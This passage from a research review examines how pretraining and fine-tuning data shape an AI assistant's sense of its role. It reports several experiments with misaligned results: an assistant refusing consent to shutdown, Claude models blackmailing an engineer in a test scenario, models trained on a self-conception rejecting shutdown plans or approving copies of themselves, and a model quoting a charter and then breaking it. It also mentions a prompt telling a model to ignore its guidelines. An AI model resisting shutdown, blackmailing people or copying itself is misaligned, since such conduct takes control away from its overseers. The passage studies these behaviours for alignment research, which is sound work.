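Wu and colleagues use "belief" only to mean a pattern of responses. Their inventory measures the probability a model assigns to each reply, not what the model writes. When they subtracted the score each reply got after the neutral prompt "Say something.", the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Much of the training's effect was apparently to make certain kinds of sentence more likely in any situation.

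Training models to speak as a person also made them lose some of an assistant's caution, even when the replies they trained on were emotionally neutral and contained no argument against caution. Afterward, Llama and Qwen models were less likely to suggest that distressed users seek help, by 33 and 23 percentage points respectively.

### Real tutors

The dialogues in these experiments came from language models. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, used real conversations between students and 21 tutors on an online mathematics platform. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all the tutors' messages to get something like an average tutor. Then they paired each tutor's real message with one from this model, and used a loss similar to that of direct preference optimisation to learn a steering direction towards the real message:

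h → h + α δᵢ v

Here h is the model's internal activity, v is a direction that all the tutors share, δᵢ is the strength for tutor i, and α sets the overall strength. No one had to describe a tutor's style in words. At low values of δᵢ, the tutors tended to encourage students and explain each step. At high values they were terse. When asked about the line in a fraction, one replied, "It means divide".

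A judge model found the steered message closer to the real tutor's style than the unsteered one in 58.7 per cent of mid-dialogue comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. But steering made the opening greetings less similar in meaning to the tutors' own.

A model can take on a manner of speaking from real conversation, but the effect is modest and may not be very specific to individual tutors. The learned strengths typically differed by only about a tenth from one tutor to the next. Since people wrote the preferred messages and a model wrote the others, the shared direction may mainly make the model sound more like a human tutor in general. Lee and colleagues also had no human raters. The training rewarded the model for producing the tutors' side of the conversation, so it didn't pick up these styles by reading alone.

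### Tracing an answer back to pretraining

All of this work adds new training to an existing model. Pretraining is harder to study, because nobody can retrain a large model thousands of times with a different text left out. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated the effect of individual texts instead:

change in log p(q) ≈ (1/N) ∇log p(q)ᵀ G⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

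Here q is an answer, z is a training text, and N is the number of training texts. Each ∇ is the change in the model's parameters that would most quickly make the answer or training text likelier, and G corrects for some parameter changes affecting the predictions more than others. A training text scores highly if learning it would also make the answer likelier.

In one of the answers, an early AI assistant at Anthropic told a user that it did not consent to being shut down and that it enjoyed living and learning. The text that most influenced this answer in a model with 52 billion parameters was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a ship's computer, learns that the crew are leaving. The next most influential was a story about a man dying of thirst in the desert, face to face with a snake. Another described chronic illness as an argument between somebody's body, brain and bowels.

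The man in the desert wants to go on living, a wish the assistant's answer also expresses, but he isn't a machine and nobody asks him to consent to anything. Grosse and colleagues found no sentences nearly identical to the answer's in the texts they searched, so they concluded that the model was imitating at an abstract level. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts instead included passages on Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics, which merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer.

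Even for the larger model, most of the influential texts for this answer were science fiction about lifelike AI, so the assistant may have learned more from fictional AIs like Hal than from human characters like the man in the desert. Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pretraining data, and they found that influence was usually spread over many texts.

The larger gap is that a fine-tuned assistant refused to be shut down, but the influence scores come from pretrained models. The scores indicate which texts would make such an answer more likely before post-training, but they can't show whether post-training strengthened that tendency, weakened it or left it unchanged.

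## Does it matter whether a text shows a role or states it?

A web page can show how chatbots behave by reproducing a chat in which one tells a worried parent to see a doctor, or it can state that "chatbots usually tell parents to see a doctor." A model that learns to predict the chat can produce the reply again. The description contains no reply to copy, so the model has to work out what to say from a fact about chatbots when it later writes as one.

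If descriptions can shape behaviour, a model could learn about its role from the news reports, research papers and fiction about AI in its pretraining data, even though nobody in those texts plays that role.

### A chatbot called Pangolin

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, invented seven chatbots and fine-tuned base models on sentences describing them. Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers then told a model, in English, that Pangolin had received a question about the weather, and checked whether the model continued in German. The prompt didn't mention German, and the training data included no examples of Pangolin's replies.

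They call this ability out-of-context reasoning because the information the model needs is not in its context (the prompt). More exactly, the model's output M(x) for a prompt x depends on a training document d, and seeing how x and d are related takes some understanding.

The simplest version, which trained GPT-3 on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot, failed. The model was right at most 6 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent without training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Accuracy rose to 17 per cent when they used 300 different paraphrases of each sentence instead, and to 37 per cent when they also added descriptions and sample replies of three other chatbots, which may have taught the model that descriptions predict behaviour.

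These averages combine very different results for individual chatbots. In the 37 per cent version, GPT-3 always produced Quokka's sentence but never answered in German as Pangolin. Models did better on Pangolin in a test that should have been harder, where the prompt mentioned only the AI assistant of a company called Latent and the model had to remember that Latent made Pangolin. With one wording of that prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. Yet no model averaged more than 9 per cent across all seven chatbots in that test. Even small models could recite what each chatbot did, so the difficulty was mostly in acting on that knowledge.

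Descriptions may matter more when a model has also seen demonstrations. In the 2023 paper *Tell, don't show*, adding descriptions to demonstrations changed the odds of a model opening with "Sorry" rather than "Sure" by a factor of about 1.8.

They can also affect what later training finds. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

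R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y)

where y is the review, sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive it is, and german(y) is 1 if it is in German and 0 otherwise. A model that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88 per cent of the time after 500 steps. A control model, whose data lacked only those descriptions, never discovered the bonus. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, and the descriptions apparently made it try German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) looked for a similar head start when fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on a chatbot's behaviour, and found no significant difference.

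### Whose descriptions does a model believe?

Descriptions of AI on the web contradict one another. To test how a model handles this, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, which agreed with TechNews in a fixed share of cases. When asked what the other 20 chatbots did, GPT-3 gave TechNews's version 98 per cent of the time if TechNews had always been right, 92 per cent if it had been right three times in four, and 60 per cent if the two sources had been equally reliable.

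So a model can learn which source is more reliable. But this test only required it to repeat a description, and early attempts to get it to act on the more reliable source's descriptions were inconclusive.

The reputation of the sources a document cites seems to have little effect on whether a model takes up its claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on thousands of documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none. The model took up the claim about equally each time. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another.

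The two findings are compatible. In the TechNews experiment, the training data showed which source was right, while Slocum and colleagues changed only the names attached to documents that all agreed. They also kept the documents factual in style, so their experiment can't show whether a model discounts a thriller's portrayal of AI.

### Pretraining on well-behaved and badly behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of descriptions of AI in pretraining itself. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then mid-trained on 50 billion more. One model had ordinary data. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove the 9.3 per cent of pretraining data flagged as being about AI or sinister non-human minds. The other two had the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of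 synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. Each both described what somebody else's AI chose in a difficult situation and explained why it rejected the alternative.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from material on AI safety. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers told the model that it was an AI and gave it two actions to choose from. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which the model chose the bad action. Small models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so each score is an average over eight prompts, which use four layouts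 with the options in both orders.

The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. They did not cover the other 1,503, so those questions test whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations. The table gives the misalignment scores. The post-trained models were told to act as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant".

| Pretraining data | Base model, covered | Base model, not covered | Post-trained, covered | Post-trained, not covered |
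|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent, so the ordinary base model's 45 per cent shows little preference for either kind of action. The fall to 9 per cent is much clearer evidence, and the score also fell on questions without matching documents. Adding badly behaved AIs raised the score by only 6 points on questions with matching documents and had almost no effect on the others.

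All four models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations followed by direct preference optimisation. Without a system message, the gap between the ordinary model and the one trained on documents with well-behaved AIs shrank from 36 points to 22, so the documents still had a substantial influence after post-training.

The model that had read about badly behaved AIs ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the simple idea that models become what they read. Tice and colleagues suggest that learning about bad behaviour early may make it easier to remove in post-training. When they added the documents about badly behaved AIs only in mid-training or just after it, the model still chose the bad action in over 42 per cent of covered questions after post-training, more often than the ordinary model did.

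The models trained on texts with well-behaved AIs scored two to four points lower on average in tests of general ability, so a collapse in ability can't account for the results. But the researchers could train each version only once, and they tested the models by having them choose between two described actions, which is very different from taking one. Their post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now use.

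They also tried stories, including public-domain novels rewritten to give characters like Huckleberry Finn a kind AI companion. The stories lowered misalignment much less than the documents about specific situations did. But much of the novels' text is plot and scenery, and they rarely put the AI in the kind of situation the test covers, so the result is weak evidence about fiction in general.

### Telling a model what "I" refers to

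The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* described good conduct, whereas Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, told models only what they were. When a model writes "I", the word could refer to its weights (its parameters), the process now running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The researchers fine-tuned five open models, some already assistants, on one of these self-conceptions at a time.

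Each self-conception had 1,200 short dialogues in which a user asked about the assistant's identity and the assistant answered. The answers explained what counts as the same self, which changes would produce a different one, and when the self ends. Another model checked that no dialogue stated or implied a preference, an intention, a value judgement or a claim about consciousness.

The researchers then described a maintainer's plan to end one of the five things, for instance by deleting every copy of the weights, and asked the model to approve or reject it. They also asked whether an identical deployment elsewhere was the model itself, and whether to approve an extra copy with no practical benefit. The table shows averages across the five models.

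| What "I" refers to | Change in rejecting plans to end it | Calls an identical deployment itself | Approves copying itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | under 1% | 15% |
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 53% |
| Running process | +52 points | 0% | 24% |
| Model family | +27 points | 39% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 points | 80% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 83% | 45% |

In 14 of 20 cases, the models became more willing to let the maintainer end something they had not learned to identify with, so they didn't become more resistant to change in general.

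Repeated words can't easily explain this pattern either. A model trained to identify with its weights approved its own shutdown, including the deletion of its weights, 74 per cent of the time when an identical deployment would take over its work, but only 18 per cent of the time when an unrelated model would. So it probably hadn't just learned to object whenever someone mentions deleting its weights.

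Hao and Ho attribute these effects to the logical structure of each self-conception. That can't be the whole explanation, because "deleting this file ends me" is no reason to object unless the model also tends to avoid being ended. The dialogues didn't contain that tendency, so it presumably came from earlier training. One possible source, based on Grosse and colleagues' influence scores, is stories about characters who want to go on living. If so, a description of the model's role can change its behaviour by connecting the role to a tendency the model learned from other text.

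The experiment doesn't cleanly separate describing a role from demonstrating it. The assistant gave every description in its own turn, as "I", so the training also demonstrated an assistant talking about itself that way. Each version had only one training run. The tests recorded choices between labelled options, and no model had any means of copying itself.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

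Anthropic's researchers compared examples of good conduct with and without explanations. In one of their tests, Claude plays an AI at a fictional company and learns from emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations similar to those in three tests of misconduct. This lowered its rate of misconduct on the tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new replies using a system message that encouraged the assistant to think about its obligations, and deleted that message before training. These replies tended to explain why the assistant was refusing, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

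The assistant behaved acceptably in both sets of transcripts, so the action itself cannot explain the improvement. The reasons are the most likely cause, though the system message may have improved the replies in other ways.

In another dataset, the user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens in which the assistant resists temptation and explains itself. The assistant never had to resist anything in the advice data, so the model must have applied to itself the principles that the assistant explained to users.

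Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and act, together with stories about admirable AIs. Training on both lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

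These stories did better than the rewritten novels in *Alignment Pretraining*, possibly because Kutasov and colleagues had narrators describe the AI's reasoning and feelings as it made decisions. But the models and tests also differed. Stories about human characters also changed the Assistant's behaviour, so narration alone can evidently teach an assistant something.

A model can only use a description of its role if it recognises the role as its own. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about himself. He might read that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but he won't take any until he suspects that he is Brad Pitt. A similar gap remained after training on documents about Claude. The models gave different answers when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test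 when the scenario gave the AI another name.

### The same content in two forms

In most of these comparisons, the content changes along with the form. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that Llama 3.1 8B scored 77 per cent on a test of compassion for animals after training on documents, and 40 per cent after training on questions and answers with similar content. But the answers were short and the training excluded the questions from the loss, so the model learned to predict 5.12 million tokens in the documents and only 0.19 million in the answers. The documents' advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

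Kutasov and colleagues came closer to holding the content constant. They turned each document about the constitution into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with a lightly rephrased version of the document. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, and that the chats may partly teach them that the assistant invents facts about itself.

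The loss mask may explain some of that difference. Slocum and colleagues found that chats about a false fact worked less well than documents when the model was trained to predict only the assistant's words, but just as well when it was trained to predict both speakers' words. But the assistant in these chats states facts, so neither experiment compares describing a behaviour with demonstrating it.

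Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, made that comparison in an invented world where a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run, either by picking the cheapest or by following a charter with seven rules. They trained models on documents about the charter in mid-training, then on following instructions, and finally on examples of correct choices. Those examples covered five of the rules, and the other two appeared only in the mid-training documents.

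The documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. The documents included demonstrations of models obeying the rules, so the researchers replaced the demonstrations for these two rules with the same number of tokens of description. The documents then helped less. Baines and colleagues put the reduction at "a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma, but it is unclear whether these figures are the share of the benefit that remained or the share that was lost.

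This is the closest any of these studies comes to varying only the form, and demonstrations worked better. But texts with the same number of tokens can still differ in content. A worked example shows how a rule applies to particular ships and prices, which a general description may leave out. That difference could also explain why this result seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*. In that paper, the transcripts with reasons contained both the conduct and the explanation, so the results show that explanations improve demonstrations, but not that explanations can replace them.

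Descriptions had more effect when the examples fit more than one motive. Baines and colleagues trained models on 8,192 choices in which the cheapest ship was also the one the charter required. In later choices where the two ships differed, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose the cheapest ship 92 per cent of the time if it had read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Earlier in 2026, Li and colleagues found that mid-training can steer models in this way.

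The effect was fragile, however. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the charter model's compliance fell from 90 to 13 per cent, despite mid-training on 190 million tokens of text. Its answers in conversation still supported the charter about as often as before.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect in another model, Gemma 4 26B, even when the training choices were consistent with both motives. When the model did not reason in writing, reading about the charter raised compliance by 8 points after reinforcement learning, compared with 34 points after supervised fine-tuning. A version that reasoned in writing before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest ship anyway.

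## When does training make a model speak as an AI, and how far does the change reach?

Most developers release only the finished assistant, so outsiders can't see when in training it started calling itself an AI. Pythia and OLMo 2 are exceptions, because their developers also published versions saved during training. Šekrst tested these versions on a fixed set of forty items. Šekrst also counted phrases in training data and found that assistants' stock sentences were rare in pretraining text but common in post-training data.

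The tests covered 66 checkpoints (saved versions) from pretraining, 34 of Pythia-410M and 32 of OLMo 2 1B. They also covered OLMo 2 1B after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and as the released assistant, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. In total, the models wrote about 90,000 continuations.

The largest model in the study has 1.4 billion parameters. The assistants most people use are far larger and have had much more post-training. The results show what each training stage did to one small assistant, and larger ones may differ.

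### What each stage changed

Most of the continuations answered one of ten questions, such as "Are you conscious?" and "Are you afraid of being shut down?". Šekrst presented each question in five ways, including as a plain question, in a story where a chatbot answers it, and after a statement that the model had no inner life.

Pythia's training text dates from before chat assistants were common, and Pythia-410M almost never wrote as an AI. Only 62 of its 42,500 continuations contained a first-person claim to be one, and all 62 looked accidental on inspection.

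Šekrst expected OLMo's base model to pick up the way assistants talk because its web text includes assistant chats, but it did so only to a small extent. Claims to be an AI had appeared by 147 billion tokens, and from then until four trillion tokens there were between 6 and 45 per 1,250 continuations. About three quarters of them came from the story about a chatbot. The base model hardly ever answered a plain question as a chatbot.

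Post-training changed this. The table shows the results for the tuned versions with and without their chat template. The base model has no template, so its figure is the same in both rows.

| Share of continuations | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Released assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be an AI, with template | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Claims to be an AI, no template | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
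| Says yes to a plain question, with template | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Says yes to a plain question, no template | 30.0% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Says no after the prompt denies it an inner life, with template | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Says no after the prompt denies it an inner life, no template | 53.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 48.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model speak as an AI, and DPO added little to that. DPO's main effect was on what this speaker claims. It halved the share of affirmative answers to plain questions, which supervised fine-tuning had barely changed. (A program sorted the answers by looking for words like "yes" and "no", which occur in all sorts of text, so the base model's 30 per cent doesn't mean that it claimed to be conscious that often.)

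The restraint was easy to undo. When the prompt told the model to ignore its guidelines and say plainly whether it was conscious, the version after supervised fine-tuning said yes in 3 of 25 samples, and the released assistant said yes in 19 of 25. The later training stages had made the model less likely to claim consciousness in reply to a plain question, but more likely to when an instruction encouraged it. Those stages may have taught it to follow instructions more closely in general.

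### Taking the template away

Without the template, the tuned versions' answers to the plain questions and to the prompts denying them an inner life returned to roughly the base model's levels. They still claimed to be an AI about three to four times as often as the base model did.

One change didn't depend on the template. Šekrst gave every version of the model the plain text "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. In the base model, "access" had a probability of 96 per cent and "feelings" 0.1 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning, "access" had 24 per cent and "feelings" 25 per cent.

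Supervised fine-tuning seems to have changed both factors in the role-inference formula. The model learned what an AI is likely to say, and that knowledge is available in any format. It also learned to treat the template as strong evidence that an AI is speaking, and without the template it usually writes as somebody else. The comparison is rough because plain text is an unusual input for a model tuned on chats.

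Larger models also depend on the chat format, at least in informal trials. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting. The model continued the text as if it were part of a data file from a programming notebook, much as a base model might.

### Why the diary describes a human day

Even with the template in place, OLMo didn't always write as an AI. Šekrst asked the released assistant to write a diary entry as itself, about today, and 24 of the 25 entries described a human life. The writer walked by a river, woke to birdsong or went jogging in a park.

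The simplest explanation is that people wrote the diaries in the training data. The word "diary" makes a human author likely, and here it had more influence than either the template or the words "as yourself". Šekrst accepts this and argues that the model's denials of consciousness should be explained the same way, because a question about consciousness in a chat makes an assistant's stock denial likely. On this view, "I" refers to whichever speaker the context suggests, so neither the diary nor the denial is good evidence of what the model is like inside.

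But the two habits probably have different origins. Few of the example dialogues in which the assistant calls itself an AI are likely to have included a request for its diary, so the model presumably relied on what it had learned from people.

The model's size may account for part of the result. When Šekrst asked for the diary of a fictional AI, only 12 of the 25 entries had any AI content, so the model often described a human day even when asked for an AI's. Šekrst knows of no test of whether a much larger assistant would write its diary as an AI without a hint.

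An informal experiment with somewhat larger models supports the same conclusion. The forum post *What am I if not an AI* describes using reinforcement learning to stop Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B from calling themselves AIs, without specifying what they should be instead. When asked about an ordinary day, Llama consistently answered as a park ranger called Emily. But the reward also favoured engaging and coherent answers, which may have encouraged colourful biographies.

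### A coin flip in the user's message

Marks and colleagues used a coin flip to test whether the Assistant's role is confined to its own turns or also affects what the model predicts a user will write.

In their test, a user offers two tasks, one for heads and one for tails, and announces the flip. The text stops right after "it came up", so the next word is part of the user's message. In one example, heads meant calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

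The researchers built 50 variants from five tasks the model tends to choose and five it tends to avoid, putting each task on both sides of the coin across the variants. The finished model generally favoured the side that led to the task it tends to choose. Its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50 per cent.

The tuned model favors the coin result that the Assistant would prefer, even though the coin is fair and the Assistant isn't the one reporting the result. The usual loss mask also keeps post-training from directly teaching the model what users write. If the Assistant were simply a character that the model plays when its turn comes, the tuned model should treat the coin as the base model does.

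### The same test on open models

Nguyen repeated the test on Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Ten harmless and ten harmful tasks make 100 pairs. Each pair appeared in four arrangements, which varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin each one was on, for a total of 400 items. A model that simply likes the word "heads", or the task it reads first, therefore gets no credit for it. The score is

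bias = average of [p(harmless side) − p(harmful side)] / [p(heads) + p(tails)]

where p is the probability the model gives each word. A fair coin scores 0, and a coin that always picks the harmless task scores 1.

Base models stayed near 0, though the largest Qwen was a mild exception. Most tuned models favoured the harmless task. Nguyen also asked six of them, on the assistant's own turn, which task in each pair they would prefer. They always chose the harmless one, so Nguyen measured how strongly they preferred it. The last column of the table shows how closely this strength matched the coin-flip bias across the 100 pairs.

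| Tuned model | Coin-flip bias | Correlation with the assistant's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.58 | 0.47 |

The more the assistant disliked the harmful task, the more the model tended to bias the user's coin away from it. This is good evidence that the bias is related to the assistant's preferences. Nguyen says the bias grows with model size within each family, except for Gemma 3 4B, which leaned slightly towards harmful tasks for no known reason. But in the figures above, Qwen 14B has a larger bias than Qwen 32B.

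The bias appeared with and without the chat template, whereas OLMo 2 1B mostly stopped speaking as an AI without it. Model size could explain the difference. So could the prompts, since the coin-flip message is clearly a request to an assistant in any format, while a bare question about consciousness could be addressed to anyone.

### The stage where the bias appears

To find out when the bias arises, Nguyen tested the published stages of two 32-billion-parameter models from the OLMo 3 family. In OLMo 3.1 Instruct, the bias stayed at about 0.1 through supervised fine-tuning and jumped to about 0.4 at DPO. OLMo 3 Think, a version trained to reason at length before answering, went through the same sequence of stages, but its bias stayed near the base model's level.

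So DPO alone doesn't produce the bias. The Instruct model's preference data compares replies in ordinary chats, so training on it has many chances to reward good conduct. The Think model's data compares a strong and a weak reasoner on reasoning tasks. Nguyen suggests this difference matters, which is plausible, but the two pipelines also differ in other ways.

DPO may also have strengthened a bias that the base model already had. When Nguyen read provisional predictions from inside the network, the base model's bias reached 0.31 in the later layers, and the final layers reduced it to about 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning removed most of this hidden bias, and DPO brought it back at about twice the strength. Text written by people may therefore have given the base model a slight expectation that harmless tasks win.

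### When harmful advice changes the coin

Nguyen also tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports. Such narrow training tends to make an assistant behave badly in unrelated situations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bias fell from 0.08 to −0.17 after training on the financial advice and to −0.14 after the sports advice, so the coin now favoured harmful tasks. It was close to zero after the medical advice.

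Llama's bias reversed partly because it was weak to begin with. The bias of Qwen 2.5 14B changed roughly twice as much, falling from above 0.6 to about 0.11 after training on the financial and sports advice, but it stayed above zero. The bias of Qwen 2.5 32B fell only modestly.

These results suggest that the coin's bias depends on the assistant's character, and they help to rule out a simpler explanation, that post-training teaches the model something about users. A model that learned about users from the many harmful requests in safety training should expect them to want harmful tasks, the opposite of what Nguyen found. Ordinary chat data could instead teach it that most users want harmless help. But training on the harmful-advice data weakened or reversed the bias, even though the users in that data also made ordinary requests and only the assistant's replies were bad.

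### Recognising its own text

Post-training also changes how a model treats text that it wrote itself. Pretraining does not reward a model for distinguishing its own writing from anyone else's, but when a chatbot writes a reply, its input for each new word includes the words it has already written. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether post-trained models respond differently to their own words.

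They measured entropy, a number for how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens w, and H is close to 0 when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median H was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text.

Because chat replies might be easier to predict than web pages, Asvin and Lindsey also compared chat replies with each other. They had five tuned models answer the same 20 questions, then gave every model all five sets of answers. Each model was most certain when reading its own answers. This can't be because one set was easier to predict, since that would have made every model most certain about the same set. The base version of Llama 70B showed no such advantage for the tuned version's answers.

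The effect was essentially absent in models with around 2 billion parameters and largest in those with around 70 billion. Šekrst's one-billion-parameter assistant was therefore unlikely to show it, and studies of small models could miss other effects of post-training too.

The base version of OLMo 3 32B was about equally certain about its own text and other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, it was more certain about its own text when the text appeared in an assistant turn, but less certain when it appeared in a user turn or without a chat template. After DPO, it was more certain about its own text in all three formats, and reinforcement learning increased the difference.

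This is surprising because supervised fine-tuning and DPO use replies collected beforehand, so the model doesn't have to continue from its own output. One possible explanation is that a model's confidence reinforces itself. A model mostly writes tokens it considers likely, so its own text rarely surprises it, and even a base model becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens. Training on assistant replies may make that tendency much stronger. When Asvin and Lindsey steered Llama's internal activity along directions that track surprise, its uncertainty changed accordingly.

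If that is the whole explanation, "recognise" may be too strong a word, since the model could be responding to how well the text fits its predictions rather than to who wrote it.

### Settling on an answer before the first word

Another experiment suggests that tuned models also keep track of what they were going to say. Asvin and Lindsey gave Llama 70B eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 replies to each. For every prompt, the tuned model's replies covered fewer topics than the base model's. When the researchers started the reply with "Haggis is", the tuned model was less certain about the rest than when the user had asked about haggis, while the base model was more certain.

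A tuned model given an open prompt seems to have narrowed the possibilities considerably before its first word, unlike the chatbot in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions, which has not settled on an answer when the game begins.

The model could also report when someone else had started its reply. To test what these reports depended on, the researchers replaced the model's stored record of an open prompt with the record of a prompt about one specific topic. In all eight cases, this could make the model say that a reply it had written freely was partly someone else's. When the researchers instead made the record match an opening they had supplied, the model mostly stopped reporting the interference. The reports didn't depend on the internal signals for surprise, so the model seems to use one mechanism to tell users that a text isn't its own and another to become less certain when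 reading it.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found another ability that appears with DPO in OLMo 3.1 32B. The model can notice when researchers have inserted a concept into its internal activity. The researchers trained the pre-DPO version on 5,000 preference pairs. With the drift setting β at 0.1, the model's correct detection rate was 14 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate. With β at 0.5, which holds the model closer to its starting point, detection did not improve. The coin-flip bias, the model's wider response to its own text and this ability all appear at the same stage, but the evidence comes from one developer's closely related models.

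### A wider character or a biased predictor?

Nguyen leaves open two explanations of the coin flip. The network may still be a neutral predictor, but with the Assistant's traits carrying over into what it writes for other speakers, which Marks and colleagues call "persona leakage". Or post-training may have given the network itself preferences that affect its predictions whoever is speaking. Both explanations predict that the coin will be biased and that harmful fine-tuning could reverse the bias.

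*What would it mean if assistants are privileged* quotes a finding from Gurnee and colleagues that suggests how leakage might happen. A user mentions taking a dangerous dose of Tylenol and says the pain is gone. Before the user has asked for anything, the tuned model's internal activity corresponds to words like "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's corresponds to "pain" and "feels". Post-training rewards a model for using the user's words to prepare a good reply, so an early safety assessment makes sense. In the coin-flip test, a similar assessment of the two tasks could affect the model's prediction of the user's next word.

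Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside Gemma 3 27B, one of the models with a strong coin-flip bias. They found a direction in its internal activity that predicts which tasks the default Assistant will choose. They then told the model to play other characters, including an evil one. The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but at 0.24 with the direction's predictions. The second correlation is weak, but it would have been negative if the direction were a fixed record of the Assistant's preferences.

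Steering had a much clearer effect. Strengthening the direction for one task and weakening it for the other raised the characters' average probability of choosing the first task from about 5 to about 95 per cent. The characters seem to share some of the mechanism that produces preferences, though the preferences themselves depend on the character. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a common set of preferences underlying all the characters.

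This slightly favours leakage, because preferences that belonged to the network itself should show up whichever character it plays. But all these characters answered as the assistant, so the study doesn't show whose preferences are active when the model predicts a user.

Nguyen proposes training models to be characters with different tastes and checking whether the coin flip's outcome matches each character's tastes. Another untested variation would replace the user and the assistant with two other people, one of whom flips a coin to decide what the other has to do. If the model still favoured the harmless task, post-training would also have changed how it predicts conversations between other people.

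## Which human assumptions remain after assistant training?

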